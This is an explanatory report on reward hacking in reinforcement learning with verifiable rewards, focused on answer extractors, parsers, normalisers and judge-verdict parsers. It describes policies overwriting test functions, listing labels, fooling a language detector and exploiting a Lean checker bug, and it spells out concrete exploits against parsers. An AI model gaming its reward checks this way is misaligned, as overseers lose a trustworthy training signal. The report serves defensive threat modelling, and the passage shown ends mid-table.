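# Reward hacking through parsers, answer extractors and other auxiliary parts of the reward pipeline

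## How a model's output becomes a reward

Reward hacking occurs when a system trained by reinforcement learning gets more reward than its designers intended by exploiting a loophole in the process that computes the reward. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) gave nearly this definition in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, when most examples came from video games. Large language models now do this too, including by exploiting the small, easily overlooked programs that process a model's output before it is checked for correctness.

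A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a sampling program draws one. In reinforcement learning, a rule for choosing actions is called a policy, which Leike and colleagues define as a mapping from the history so far to a distribution over the next action. For a language model, the policy is the model being trained. In each round of training, the trainer gives the policy a question, samples several responses, assigns each a numerical reward, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward responses more likely. The reward is the only feedback, and it doesn't include an explanation of why a response earned it.

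Sometimes the reward comes from an automatic check, such as a comparison with an answer key, instead of a model of human preferences. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The training recipe for the Tülu 3 models introduced the term, and the Chinese company DeepSeek then made the approach popular, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in such checks. The approach is cheap because no annotator has to read the model's outputs, and many people assumed it would be hard to game.

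The reward pipeline is everything between the policy's raw output and the final numerical reward. One stage, the grader, decides whether an answer is right. It may be an equality test, a suite of software tests, or a second language model acting as a judge. The other stages are auxiliary components that decode, split, search and tidy the text. Research papers tend to call the whole pipeline "the verifier", which obscures the distinction between the grader and the auxiliary components. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026), an audit of verifiers, more concretely describes a verifier as a program that extracts a substring, normalises it and compares it with a reference.

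### One response, stage by stage

Suppose a policy is asked what three tickets cost at 400 dollars each. It does the multiplication inside reasoning tags, then writes `$1,200` inside answer tags. The dataset's own solution ends with 1200 in a LaTeX box, which mathematics datasets use to frame a final result. PyTorch's *Source code for torchrl.envs.llm.reward.math*, a reward parser for competition mathematics, is short enough to trace by hand, and a few other libraries differ from it in some design choices.

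The policy's output is a list of integers, one per token, so a tokenizer first has to turn it back into text. PyTorch's parser decodes the list and cuts off the marker that ends the response. verl, another training library, drops every special token while decoding, so the scoring function receives text without stray control markers. verl can also put a time limit on scoring, because a pattern search or symbolic comparison may take a very long time on a long, degenerate response. If scoring exceeds the limit, the response gets a score of 0.

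Next, the pipeline has to separate the answer from the reasoning, which contains other numbers (400, 3, perhaps the result of a false start). Verifiers, a library for building training environments, includes a parser that keeps only the text after the closing reasoning tag. PyTorch's parser instead searches the whole response for the first pair of answer tags, so if a pair occurred inside the reasoning, the parser would use that pair instead of the real answer. This search is also the format check, and a response passes if there is any text between answer tags. The parser also records whether the reasoning tags are present, but this doesn't affect the reward.

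The answer extractor is the code that finds the final answer inside the longer response. Here it returns `$1,200`. Extraction rules vary. In strict mode, Oumi's extractor for grade-school arithmetic takes the last number that follows four hash marks. A simpler rule takes the last number anywhere in the response, but loose rules like this can extract the wrong number. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes an evaluation in which a model used all 512 of its allowed tokens on reasoning and never reached the boxed answer. A fallback rule extracted an intermediate number instead, which made the model look broken. The same model scored 90.5% with a higher token limit, reasoning mode turned off, and extraction only from the box.

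`$1,200` and `1200` are different strings, so a normaliser has to convert them to a common form before they are compared. PyTorch's parser first tries to pass both strings to Math-Verify, a library whose documentation, in the copy at Ecosyste.ms, describes converting answers into symbolic expressions and then comparing them with the reference. If Math-Verify is missing or raises an error, the parser falls back on a few lines of string replacement that delete spaces, commas, dollar signs and some LaTeX layout commands. Both strings are then `1200`, so the equality test, which is the grader here, succeeds.

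Many tasks can't be graded with an equality test. For those, the pipeline sends the response to a judge model, usually with the question and a reference answer, and a verdict parser then turns the judge's written reply into a reward. The example parser in Verifiers' *judge rubric* documentation returns 1.0 if the letters "yes" occur anywhere in the reply. For the ticket question, a judge would presumably write "Yes", and the parser would work correctly. But it would also return 1.0 for "No, that was yesterday's price", because "yesterday's" contains "yes".

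Finally, the pipeline adds up the scores. PyTorch's parser returns 1.0 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right tags and 0 for anything else, so the ticket response earns 1.0. TRL's *grpo trainer* lets the designer supply several reward functions, such as one for format and one for accuracy, and adds up their outputs. Common training algorithms then compare each response's total with the totals of other responses to the same question, and make the higher-scoring ones more likely.

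### False positives and false negatives

Small changes to the ticket example are enough to make this code fail. Had the policy written `1,200 dollars`, the string replacement would have left "1200dollars", which does not equal "1200", and a right answer would have earned 0.1. This is a false negative: a right response that the pipeline refuses reward. Now take a question whose answer is 12, and a response that offers the two numbers `1, 2`. Delete the comma and the space and "12" remains, so a wrong answer earns 1.0. This is a false positive: a wrong response that the pipeline rewards. (Both mistakes belong to the string fallback, the path the parser takes without Math-Verify.)

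Gupta and Joshi define the two error rates as conditional probabilities:

- false positive rate = P(rewarded | response is wrong)
- false negative rate = P(not rewarded | response is right)

"Right" here means right by the designer's intended standard, and designers can choose different standards. If the designer wants valid reasoning, a correct number reached through a flawed derivation is also a false positive.

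Either kind of error can have a trivial cause. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) deliberately planted errors in a verifier. Its false positives included accepting wrong answers when the response contained a certain keyword or when the number was close enough to the true one. One of its false negatives was rejecting correct answers that used a common LaTeX opening for displayed formulas.

A false negative withholds reward from a correct answer, and Verma points out that it also teaches the policy to imitate whatever notation the parser accepts. A false positive rewards a wrong answer, and if the policy can produce the same sort of wrong answer at will, it never has to solve the problem. How often each error occurs depends heavily on the grader. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, Gupta and Joshi report 10.4% false negatives and no false positives for a rule-based checker, compared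 with 16.2% false negatives and 33.6% false positives for a language model. The rule-based checker could still produce false positives during training. As Gupta and Joshi note, almost every published rate comes from a fixed set of responses, whereas training keeps changing the responses that the checker receives.

### The reward of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's researchers set out the pattern behind many of these pipelines in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, with no worked examples to imitate. Each training step used 32 questions and 16 sampled responses per question. Over 10,400 steps, this produced more than five million responses, which only a program could have scored. The model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

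The reward had two parts. The accuracy reward came from matching the final answer, which the model had to give in a specified form such as a box, or, for programming problems, from running the code against test cases. The format reward came from putting the reasoning between the designated tags. DeepSeek's researchers added the two with equal weight:

reward = accuracy reward + format reward

If the reward is the sum of a format score and a correctness score, each either 0 or 1, a policy that cannot yet solve the problems can still earn half the maximum by putting a wrong answer in the right tags.

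DeepSeek's researchers left learned reward models, which are neural networks that predict how good a response is, out of the reasoning tasks. They had observed that such models are susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning, and they said retraining them would have taken computing power and complicated the pipeline. They later used learned reward models to train the full R1 model on general requests such as creative writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because they had found that more training against those models could lead to reward hacking.

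This reason is sound, but it applies only to the grader. A neural network that scores text has weak spots nobody can list in advance, while an equality test has hardly any. But the equality test still needs a string extracted from the model's output. DeepSeek's reward module included an answer matcher and a format checker alongside the code executor, and those are ordinary programs that can have bugs. Giving up the learned reward model removed one target for exploitation but left the text-handling code in place.

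### Three kinds of exploit

Gupta and Joshi list four points where errors enter the training loop: wrong reference answers, extraction and configuration, the checker or judge, and access that lets the policy alter the verifier. Wrong reference answers are a data problem. Each of the other three allows a different kind of exploit.

The quick-start example in the Verifiers documentation illustrates a defect in an auxiliary component. It asks "What is 2+2?" and returns a reward of 1.0 if the reference answer, 4, appears anywhere in the response. A policy could earn full reward on every small sum by listing the whole numbers from 0 to 100, without adding anything. The reference answer is correct, but the example has no answer extractor to isolate the model's answer from the rest of the response. It is a toy example, but people do copy quick-start code.

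A pipeline can also extract the answer correctly but grade it by too weak a criterion. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models puzzles that describe trains and their cars and label each train eastbound or westbound. The models had to find a rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". A grader that checks only whether the answer gives every train the right label will also accept a list of the labels, such as "train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound". To detect such lists, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and checked the same answer again. Only a real rule still passes after the renaming. Out of 1,000 puzzles, GPT-5 nano took this shortcut on 368 and the full GPT-5 on 4, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 never did.

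Helff and colleagues attribute the difference to RLVR. The comparison between models supports this only weakly, since two RLVR-trained models, the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, took no shortcuts either, and the training methods of OpenAI's models are presumed rather than known. Their training experiment is much better evidence. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model that differed only in the grader. Under the weak grader, the reward and the stricter renamed check began to diverge around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. Under the strict grader, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers only one small model and one type of puzzle, but it shows that the weak grader caused the behaviour.

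In tampering, the policy changes the evaluation code. *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, describes training Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, on programming problems from the LeetCode site. The environment marked each solution by calling a function named `run_tests()`. The prompt included that name but nothing about redefining it. If a solution contained its own `run_tests()`, it replaced the real one. The policy discovered this in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps. Some of its replacement functions returned immediately, and others printed the test values without checking them. After training, 79% of responses passed only the tests they had written for themselves, and another 14% solved the problem but also overwrote the tests. Before training, the rate of actual or attempted hacking was 0.09%. The experimenters varied the function's name at evaluation, so the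 policy had not just memorised one string. A control model trained without the loophole showed almost no hacking.

Leike and colleagues drew part of this distinction in 2018. They separated reward gaming, where the agent exploits a misspecified reward function, from reward tampering, where it interferes with the process that computes the reward. A better reward function can in principle fix gaming, while tampering may require more secure software and hardware. The missing extractor and the train puzzles would both count as gaming under their scheme, but they are still worth separating because their repairs have little in common. Someone can fix an extractor in an afternoon without reconsidering what counts as a right answer, whereas the whole difficulty with the train puzzles was deciding what counts as one.

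From here on, this report covers only defects in auxiliary components. These are hard to separate from grader defects when a judge model receives a whole response, because the judge must both find the answer and decide whether it is right. Gupta and Joshi cite judges that approved a response containing only a colon. One could call this a failure of extraction, since there was no answer to find, or a failure of judgement, since a colon is not a correct answer to anything. For someone building a pipeline, the useful test is where a repair would work. If a few lines of code in front of the judge could have stopped the exploit by rejecting any response without an answer, the exploit belongs with the auxiliary components, even if the judge has other defects.

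## Drawing up a threat model for the pipeline

Before engineers rely on a system, they write a threat model, which describes how an adversary could misuse it. Some researchers hold that a reward based on exact matching hardly needs one. In *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave mathematics answers 1 for matching the reference and 0 otherwise, and described such matching as "unhackable rewards". Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025) went further in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, writing that a model "cannot trick a compiler or a formal proof checker".

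This is roughly right if the comparison is with a learned reward model. Cui and colleagues worried about reward models that stay fixed while the policy changes, and an equality test doesn't become outdated like that. Srivastava and Aggarwal also concede that a policy will exploit the gaps in an incomplete test suite. The proof checker is therefore the best case for their view, but a checking system of that kind has already failed.

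Lean is a programming language for mathematical proofs, and a small core program, the kernel, checks each proof. An author who wants to leave a gap writes `sorry`, and Lean normally gives a warning. In versions before 4.20.0, a search command named `apply?` could leave the same kind of gap without the warning. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) counts at least three such proofs among the claimed successes of DeepSeek-Prover-V2, a model trained to write Lean. The bug was in the code around the kernel, which reported success for proofs that had bypassed the ordinary kernel check. *LeanTree* (2025) suggests that the 7-billion-parameter version of the model may have learned to exploit this bug through reinforcement learning while the 671-billion-parameter version did not, which would help explain why the smaller model did better on some problems. This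 is an inference from finished proofs rather than a controlled result.

Gupta and Joshi name both papers as examples of the belief that these rewards resist hacking, and respond that a verifier is a program with its own failure modes. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) cites less exotic cases, in which medical question-answering models gamed an RLVR reward by revealing the answer outside its proper place or ignoring the required structure. The equality test itself is still hard to fool, so the threat model covers everything that runs before it.

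### Listing the components

A threat model starts with an inventory of every component, listing its version, its settings, its input, and the characters of that input that the policy controls. The version and settings matter because the same library can behave differently when they change. *Where the Verifier Fails* tested two configurations of Math-Verify on pairs of equivalent answers, and they disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs. The Lean bug existed only in some versions.

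In the ticket example, the policy controls every character that the format checker reads, but it writes only one of the two strings that the normaliser receives. The judge writes the text that the verdict parser reads, but it does so after reading the policy's response, so the policy has some influence over that text. This indirect control belongs in the inventory too. *Curing the Vulnerable Parser* (Bratus, Hermerschmidt and colleagues, 2017) describes the same situation in web applications, where a database takes input only from the web server, yet outsiders can attack it through text that the server passes along.

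| Component | What the policy controls | Likely error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer and decoder | Every token of the response | Either direction | Later stages score a different text from the one the policy produced |
| Format checker | Every character | False positive | The policy earns format reward with an empty or misplaced answer |
| Answer extractor | Every character, including how many candidate answers there are | False negative if strict, false positive if loose | The policy learns one notation, or offers several answers at once |
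| Normaliser | The extracted string, but not the reference | Mostly false negative; false positive where it deletes characters | Right answers earn nothing, or a wrong answer turns into the right one |
| Segmenter | The apparent number of steps and their boundaries | Either direction | The policy gains by splitting, merging or padding steps |
| Verdict parser | The judge's reply, indirectly | False positive if it searches for a word | The policy learns to provoke that word |
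| Time limit and error handler | The length and shape of the response | False negative if failure scores 0, false positive if a looser check takes over | Right answers earn nothing, or the policy reaches the looser check |

The error directions are starting guesses. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction depends more on what a checker tests and who built it than on its type. The segmenter's errors are especially hard to predict because, as Cui and colleagues observe, reasoning doesn't naturally divide into a sequence of steps. A process reward model like the one in *ScalePRM* (2025) scores each step, so moving a step boundary changes what it scores. *Stop Summation* reports that if the trainer then adds up the step rewards, the policy learns to exploit high-scoring steps.

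### Comparing the intended and accepted languages

Language-theoretic security (LangSec) is an approach to computer security that treats a program's valid inputs as a formal language, meaning a precisely defined set of strings. The input-handling code is then a recogniser, which should accept the strings in that set and reject all others. Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues observe in *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011) that programmers mostly write recognisers by hand, and that these may accept strings the specification does not allow. A component's accepted language is every string it lets through, whether or not its author intended it to.

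The same group's technical report, *Security Applications of Formal Language Theory* (2011), defines three properties that carry over directly to reward pipelines:

- A sound parser accepts only strings in its language. An unsound one can cause false positives.
- A complete parser accepts every string in its language. An incomplete one can cause false negatives.
- A terminating parser eventually halts on every input. One that doesn't needs a time limit.

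The threat model lists what each component should accept alongside what its code does accept. For example, a designer might intend PyTorch's format check to require one final answer after the reasoning, but the code accepts any text between answer tags, wherever they occur. Anything the code accepts but shouldn't is a possible false positive.

*Where the Verifier Fails* uses what it calls a contract matrix, a table of the answer forms that each verifier is meant to handle. Four verifiers accepted between 0% and 75.1% of correct answers written in a LaTeX box. The audit doesn't count the low rates as defects, because a normaliser that isn't meant to remove boxes is working as intended. But the pipeline will still reject correct boxed answers if no other component removes the boxes.

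A verifier can also accept more than the task's rules allow. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, ran Math-Verify on 100 constructed responses, 60 of which were wrong under a strict rule requiring a clearly marked final answer. Math-Verify accepted ten of the 60 because the reference value appeared somewhere in their prose. Ray calls this an accepted-language mismatch, since enforcing that rule was never part of the library's stated behavior. A stricter verifier rejected all ten and still accepted all 40 right answers. However, it failed to parse 24 of the 100 responses, compared with ten for Math-Verify, so it might reject more correct answers on real model outputs.

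Bratus and colleagues recommend the most restrictive input definition that serves the program's purpose. This conflicts with Postel's law, an old rule of internet engineering that programmers should be liberal in what they accept. Strictness causes fewer problems in training than on the internet, because the policy can adapt to it. Gupta and Joshi cite policies that learned to add a LaTeX box to satisfy Math-Verify, and one that switched to Chinese because the checker rejected answers in English. Designers can therefore use a strict rule if they would be happy to see what it requires in every response.

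### The optimiser as adversary

Bratus and colleagues distinguish between Murphy, who stands for random corruption, and Machiavelli, who crafts inputs on purpose. A policy under training starts out like Murphy. It does not intend to cheat and, in the ordinary setup, has no access to the source code. But among many thousands of scored responses, a few will happen to contain something that the pipeline wrongly rewards, and each update makes such responses more likely. After enough updates, the outputs look deliberately crafted, although nobody planned them.

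This is why keeping the code secret gives little protection. As Ray points out, the policy needs only repeated reward feedback to find exploits. Reading the source code saves a human attacker from trying millions of inputs, but a large training run tries that many anyway. Suppose one response in 10,000 contains a trigger, a feature that reliably causes a verifier error. A run of five million responses, the size of R1-Zero's, would produce about 500 responses with the trigger even if training never made it more common. In Ray's simulations, where exploits were common, a blind search usually needed no more than two attempts. Secrecy does help against exploits that sampling would never produce, such as a 30-character debugging password that a policy with access to the code could copy.

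The analogy with a human attacker fails in several places. A human attacker may need to succeed only once, but one wrongly rewarded response does almost no harm, because training amplifies an error only if the policy can reproduce it. A human can also follow a plan that yields nothing until the tenth step, while the optimiser has nothing to reinforce until some sampled response earns reward. A policy that reasons in words could work out such a plan, so this difference may shrink as models improve. On the other hand, training will pick up advantages too small for any human attacker to bother with, such as a tenth of a point for a pair of tags.

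The defender is also better off than in network security. Unlike someone defending against a human attacker, whoever runs the training can record every attempt, stop the run, repair the parser and go back to an earlier copy of the model.

### Marking where components disagree

Parser disagreement occurs when two components read the same text differently. LangSec treats any such difference as a potential vulnerability, even before anyone has found a way to exploit it. Sassaman and colleagues give an example involving the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. One certificate listed several site names, starting with www.badguy.com and including www.bank.com. OpenSSL, a widely used security library, returned only the first name, so someone who checked the certificate with it would have seen nothing wrong. But Internet Explorer accepted the certificate for the bank too, and Firefox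 accepted it for any site.

These differences don't show up in ordinary traffic, as the group's technical report notes, or in ordinary test responses. Suppose a format checker reads the first pair of answer tags and an extractor reads the last. An honest response has one pair, so both read the same text. A response with two pairs could put a well-formed number in the first to satisfy the format checker and something quite different in the second, which the extractor passes to the judge.

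*Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examines a real case of the Lean bug, in which a proof by DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B compiled successfully despite a gap left by `apply?`. The server had searched the source text for the word `sorry` and found none, but the finished proof depended on `sorryAx`, Lean's internal stand-in for a missing proof. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend inspecting the axioms that the finished proof depends on, which avoids relying on the source text.

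Sassaman and colleagues suggest looking for disagreements by giving both parsers the same input and comparing the structures they produce. This can reveal a difference but can't rule one out. An algorithm can decide whether two parsers accept the same language if their grammars are simple, but no general algorithm exists for more complex grammars.

Parsing only once is safer. Bratus and colleagues advise recognising the whole input before acting on any of it. A single component checks the input against a strict definition and builds a data object, and later code uses only that object. They call checks scattered through the program a shotgun parser. In the ticket pipeline, one parser would return the reasoning and the answer as separate fields or reject the response. The format score, the equality test and any judge would use the same fields. Tool calls also need a single parser, because two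 parsers may keep different values when a JSON object repeats a key.

A parser also has to check that its input is valid before rewriting it. PyTorch's string fallback accepts `1, 2` for 12 because it deletes characters without first checking that the text is a single number. Bratus and colleagues object to "sanitising" input this way at all, because validity depends on the entire input, not just on a few bad characters.

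### Recording what happens on failure

The threat model should list, for each component, the reward that follows from a parse error, a timeout and an empty string. These outcomes need separate counts, because a crash can look like a correct rejection. Ray gave a JSON validator 80 wrong tool calls. It accepted none of them, but only because it couldn't parse any. *Where the Verifier Fails* reports the same confusion on right answers. One verifier returned a verdict on only 87.3% of them, and every verdict was correct. All its errors were parsing failures, so improving its equality test would not have helped.

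Fallbacks need particular scrutiny. If the policy can write answers that make Math-Verify raise an error, it can get them graded by PyTorch's weaker string comparison instead. Leaving failed responses out of the update also creates a loophole, because a wrong answer that crashes the parser avoids the update that would normally make it less likely. A reward of 0 closes both loopholes but has drawbacks. Gupta and Joshi report that penalising responses cut off at the length limit adds noise to the reward, while excluding them helps when the limit is short but not when it is long.

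An empty string can earn full reward if extraction fails on both the reference and the response and returns an empty string each time, because the equality test then finds a match. Judge models are vulnerable too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with a judge model in which five of ten training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly onto empty outputs.

### Separating training from evaluation

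The last item is whether evaluation uses the same extractor as training. *Where the Verifier Fails* notes that the same verifiers are often used for both. In that case, if the policy has learned to trigger a false positive, its benchmark score rises along with its training reward. Held-out questions don't solve this, because the extractor still has the same bug.

Gupta and Joshi ask researchers to report the evaluation grader separately. It is better still to evaluate with an extractor that someone else wrote to a different rule, and to read the responses on which it disagrees with the training extractor. A gap between their scores doesn't prove that the policy is exploiting the training extractor, because extraction alone can shift scores on the MATH benchmark by up to 10 points, according to a finding Gupta and Joshi cite. Researchers should measure the gap before training starts so that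 they can tell if it grows.

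## Judging which defects training will exploit

A threat model usually lists more defects than anyone has time to repair before a run. Ranking them by how often each one causes an error works badly. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. A defect that hardly ever shows at first can ruin a run, while one that flips a fifth of all rewards may lower accuracy by a point or two. The harm depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce the error, which depends on how training turns rewards into updates.

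### What one mistaken reward is worth

Most experiments on this question use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, or a close variant. GRPO compares the group of responses to each question by giving every response an advantage, which sets how strongly the update raises or lowers its probability:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards + ε)

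The tiny constant ε only prevents division by zero. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose the policy answers a hard question eight times and is wrong every time, but a bug in the extractor gives one response a reward of 1. The mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the rewarded response gets an advantage of about +2.65 and the other seven get about −0.38 each. (Code that uses the sample standard deviation gives +2.47 and −0.35.) Because none of the responses is correct, the whole update for that question pushes the policy towards whatever set the rewarded response apart.

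The same bug has less effect on an easy question. If six of the eight responses are right and the bug rewards one of the two wrong ones, that response's advantage is only +0.38, a seventh of what it was before. False negatives have more effect on easy questions. If all eight responses are right and the pipeline rejects one because of its notation, that response gets an advantage of −2.65, which helps explain why policies drop a rejected notation so readily.

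Dividing by the standard deviation also removes the size of the reward from the calculation. PyTorch's parser gives only 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right tags. But if all eight responses are wrong and only one has the tags, that response gets an advantage of about +2.65, as if it had solved the problem. A small format bonus has a small effect only when another response in the group gets a larger reward. Dr. GRPO, a variant that Gupta and Joshi describe, leaves out the division, so a small bonus stays small. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that question.

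### Why the average error rate misleads

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the response is correct. It is systematic if its probability also depends on anything else about the question or the response, such as a keyword or a number format. A policy can learn to trigger or avoid systematic errors but not random ones.

For random errors, a single number summarises the verifier:

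J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate

A correct response receives an average reward of 1 − FNR and an incorrect one receives FPR, so the difference between them is J = 1 − FNR − FPR. J measures how much of the true signal remains after GRPO subtracts the group's mean. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses at random.

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out what this implies for GRPO. In their model, wrong solutions die out if J is positive, drift if J is zero, and take over if J is negative. As long as J is positive, noise changes how fast learning happens but not where it ends. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise, the direction of learning reversed at J = 0, as predicted. But the results did not fully match the theory. With J at 0.3, according to Gupta and Joshi, the model scored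 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, against 20.8 without noise. Real runs stop after a fixed number of steps, so slower learning means a worse model at the end.

J fails for systematic errors because it averages over all wrong responses. Suppose a checker's only mistake is to reward any response that contains a certain keyword, and 1% of wrong responses contain it. J is then 0.99, which predicts nearly perfect training. But the only wrong responses that earn the reward are those with the keyword, so training favours the keyword. Once every response contains it, the false positive rate is 100% and J has fallen to 0. Rad and colleagues allow for error rates that change during training and say that J then gives only the direction of learning at each moment. A value of J measured before the run therefore doesn't show the direction of learning later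 in the run.

### Delay, plateau and collapse

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* shows what systematic errors do to a training run by planting them in an otherwise exact verifier. Egashira, Vero and colleagues trained two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, on arithmetic with decimals, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Training ran for up to 500 steps on fresh questions, with 256 responses per step and four per question. Since the true answers were known, they could track the oracle reward (what an exact check would have given) alongside the reward the policy actually received.

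There were three outcomes besides normal learning. In a delay, the oracle reward rises more slowly but ends close to its level in clean training. In a plateau, it rises and then stalls at a lower level. In a collapse, it falls, sometimes almost to zero. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each trained model answered correctly on one attempt.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
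|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 | Normal learning |
| Random: half of wrong answers rewarded | 82.2 | 87.4 | Delay |
| Random: half of right answers refused | 84.1 | 80.0 | Delay |
| Right answers refused if the response uses a common LaTeX opening | 85.2 | 93.0 | Delay |
| Wrong answers rewarded if within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 | Plateau |
| Any response rewarded if it contains "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 | Plateau |
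| Any response rewarded if it contains "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 | Collapse |

"Delay" understates the effect on OLMo, which scored 80.0. Still, rewarding half of all wrong answers at random lowered Qwen's score by only about three points, while rewarding the single word "python" lowered it by 85. The untrained models had scored 20.6 and 16.2, so the "python" runs ended far below where they started.

A plateau happens because the responses being compared no longer differ much in reward. With the 10% tolerance, the false positive rate reached almost 100% by about step 50. From then on, nearly every response earned full reward, so nearly every advantage was zero and training gave the policy little incentive to get the last digits right.

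### Why "python" did more damage than "Certainly"

Both words earned full reward on their own, so the error rule was the same, but the policy behaved differently with each. Under "Certainly", it opened with the word and then mostly solved the problem properly. Under "python", it wrote Python-like code and made up the output because it couldn't run the code. In one example, it gave −33.054 for a sum whose answer is 79.637. Training had reinforced this whole way of answering along with the word, even though it didn't work.

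Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. They sample responses, compute each one's advantage using the exact verifier, and average over the responses that contain the trigger. For a trigger t that occurs in n of the sampled responses:

C(t) = (1 / n) × (sum of the oracle advantages of those n responses)

If C(t) is positive, responses with the trigger tend to be better than average, and if it is negative they tend to be worse. To test whether this predicts the outcome, they took 10,240 responses from an untrained model, picked out three-word phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them, and did about 60 training runs, each with a different phrase as the rewarded trigger. Four of the runs show the pattern:

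| Rewarded phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |

Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. The policy that earned reward for "reason step by" ended up repeating its prompt, which contains those words, and never gave an answer. Rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared, and the policy learned almost as well as it did under a clean verifier. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage led to a plateau even when they were rarer. Correct answers contained these phrases too, so rewarding those answers helped make the phrases more common.

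The fading is the least well explained part of this. Egashira and colleagues attribute it to the oracle reward not reinforcing such phrases, but the faulty verifier still gave full reward to any response with the phrase. Calculating the conditional advantage also requires trusted grades for a sample of responses. The run's own logs can't replace these grades, since *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves that training records can be identical even when the correct responses differ.

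The starting model can change which defects do the most harm, even within one model family, so a list of dangerous triggers made for one model is a poor guide to the next. When the same team started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, "python" did no harm because the model never wrote the word. "Certainly" did more harm than it had in the base models, and most of the numerical tolerances caused a collapse instead of a plateau.

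How reliably a trigger works also matters. When "python" earned a false reward only 80% of the time, training was slow but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50% the policy stopped exploiting it. A filter that catches half of the bad cases may therefore be enough for a trigger of this kind. Lower reliability also improved the outcome for "Certainly" and the tolerance.

### A lower error rate that did more damage

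Numerical tolerances, which are common in answer checking, can do more harm when narrowed to one side of the true value. In the same experiments, Egashira and colleagues halved the tolerance by accepting wrong answers only above the true value, or only below it. This verifier initially made strictly fewer mistakes than the symmetric one, but the trained models were worse, especially OLMo. One-sided errors teach the policy to overestimate or underestimate every time, because they lack the opposite errors that would roughly balance them out.

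### False negatives that the policy learned to get around

The most extreme false negative in these experiments rejected every correct answer written in English, which at first was nearly all of them. Both models still recovered after a long delay. Qwen switched to Chinese, as mentioned earlier, which the rule permitted. OLMo kept answering in English. The verifier identified the language with langdetect, an ordinary open-source library, and OLMo learned to add repetitive English words that made langdetect misclassify the response.

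This is a clear example of a policy learning to fool an auxiliary component unrelated to mathematics. The code accepted more than the designer's rule ("not in English") allowed, and the pressure to escape a false negative was enough for the policy to find the gap. The arithmetic was still right, so accuracy alone would have looked like a recovery.

The policy cannot work around some false negatives. If a pipeline rejects every correct answer in a whole area, such as geometry, then every response in a geometry question's group scores zero. The policy gets no signal from these questions, so its performance on geometry can at best plateau.

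### What occasional access to an exact check can do

An exact check that is impractical to run at every step may still be worth running at some steps. Egashira and colleagues alternated the faulty verifier with the exact one. Using the exact verifier every tenth step was enough for runs that had plateaued to keep improving, though with a delay. For "python", this only slowed the collapse, and preventing it required the exact verifier every second step.

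In most cases the policy kept producing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The faulty verifier then gave every response full reward, so all the advantages on the steps it scored were zero, and the policy learned only from the steps scored by the exact check. The repaired runs therefore work, but the resulting model still produces the trigger, which would become a problem again if someone removed the exact check.

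### Verifiers that rank responses wrongly

GRPO compares responses with each other, so a verifier that gets every score wrong but keeps the order right should do little harm. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task to test this. A program allows or blocks an AI agent's tool calls according to ten features, such as the user's role or whether the message contains credentials. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it. There are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, so a computer can work out exactly which features mattered and score each explanation for citing those and no others.

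They then damaged this exact verifier in seven ways and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each version. Before training, they measured each version's selection error and the gap between its scores and the true scores. The selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. The sign of the gap shows whether the verifier scores explanations too high on average (optimistic) or too low (pessimistic). The model started at a true score of 0.731, and training on the exact reward raised it to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

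| Damaged verifier | Selection error | Gap | True score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks only the words "allowed" or "blocked" | 0.453 | Optimistic | 0.714 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.209 | Optimistic | 0.667, 0.639 |
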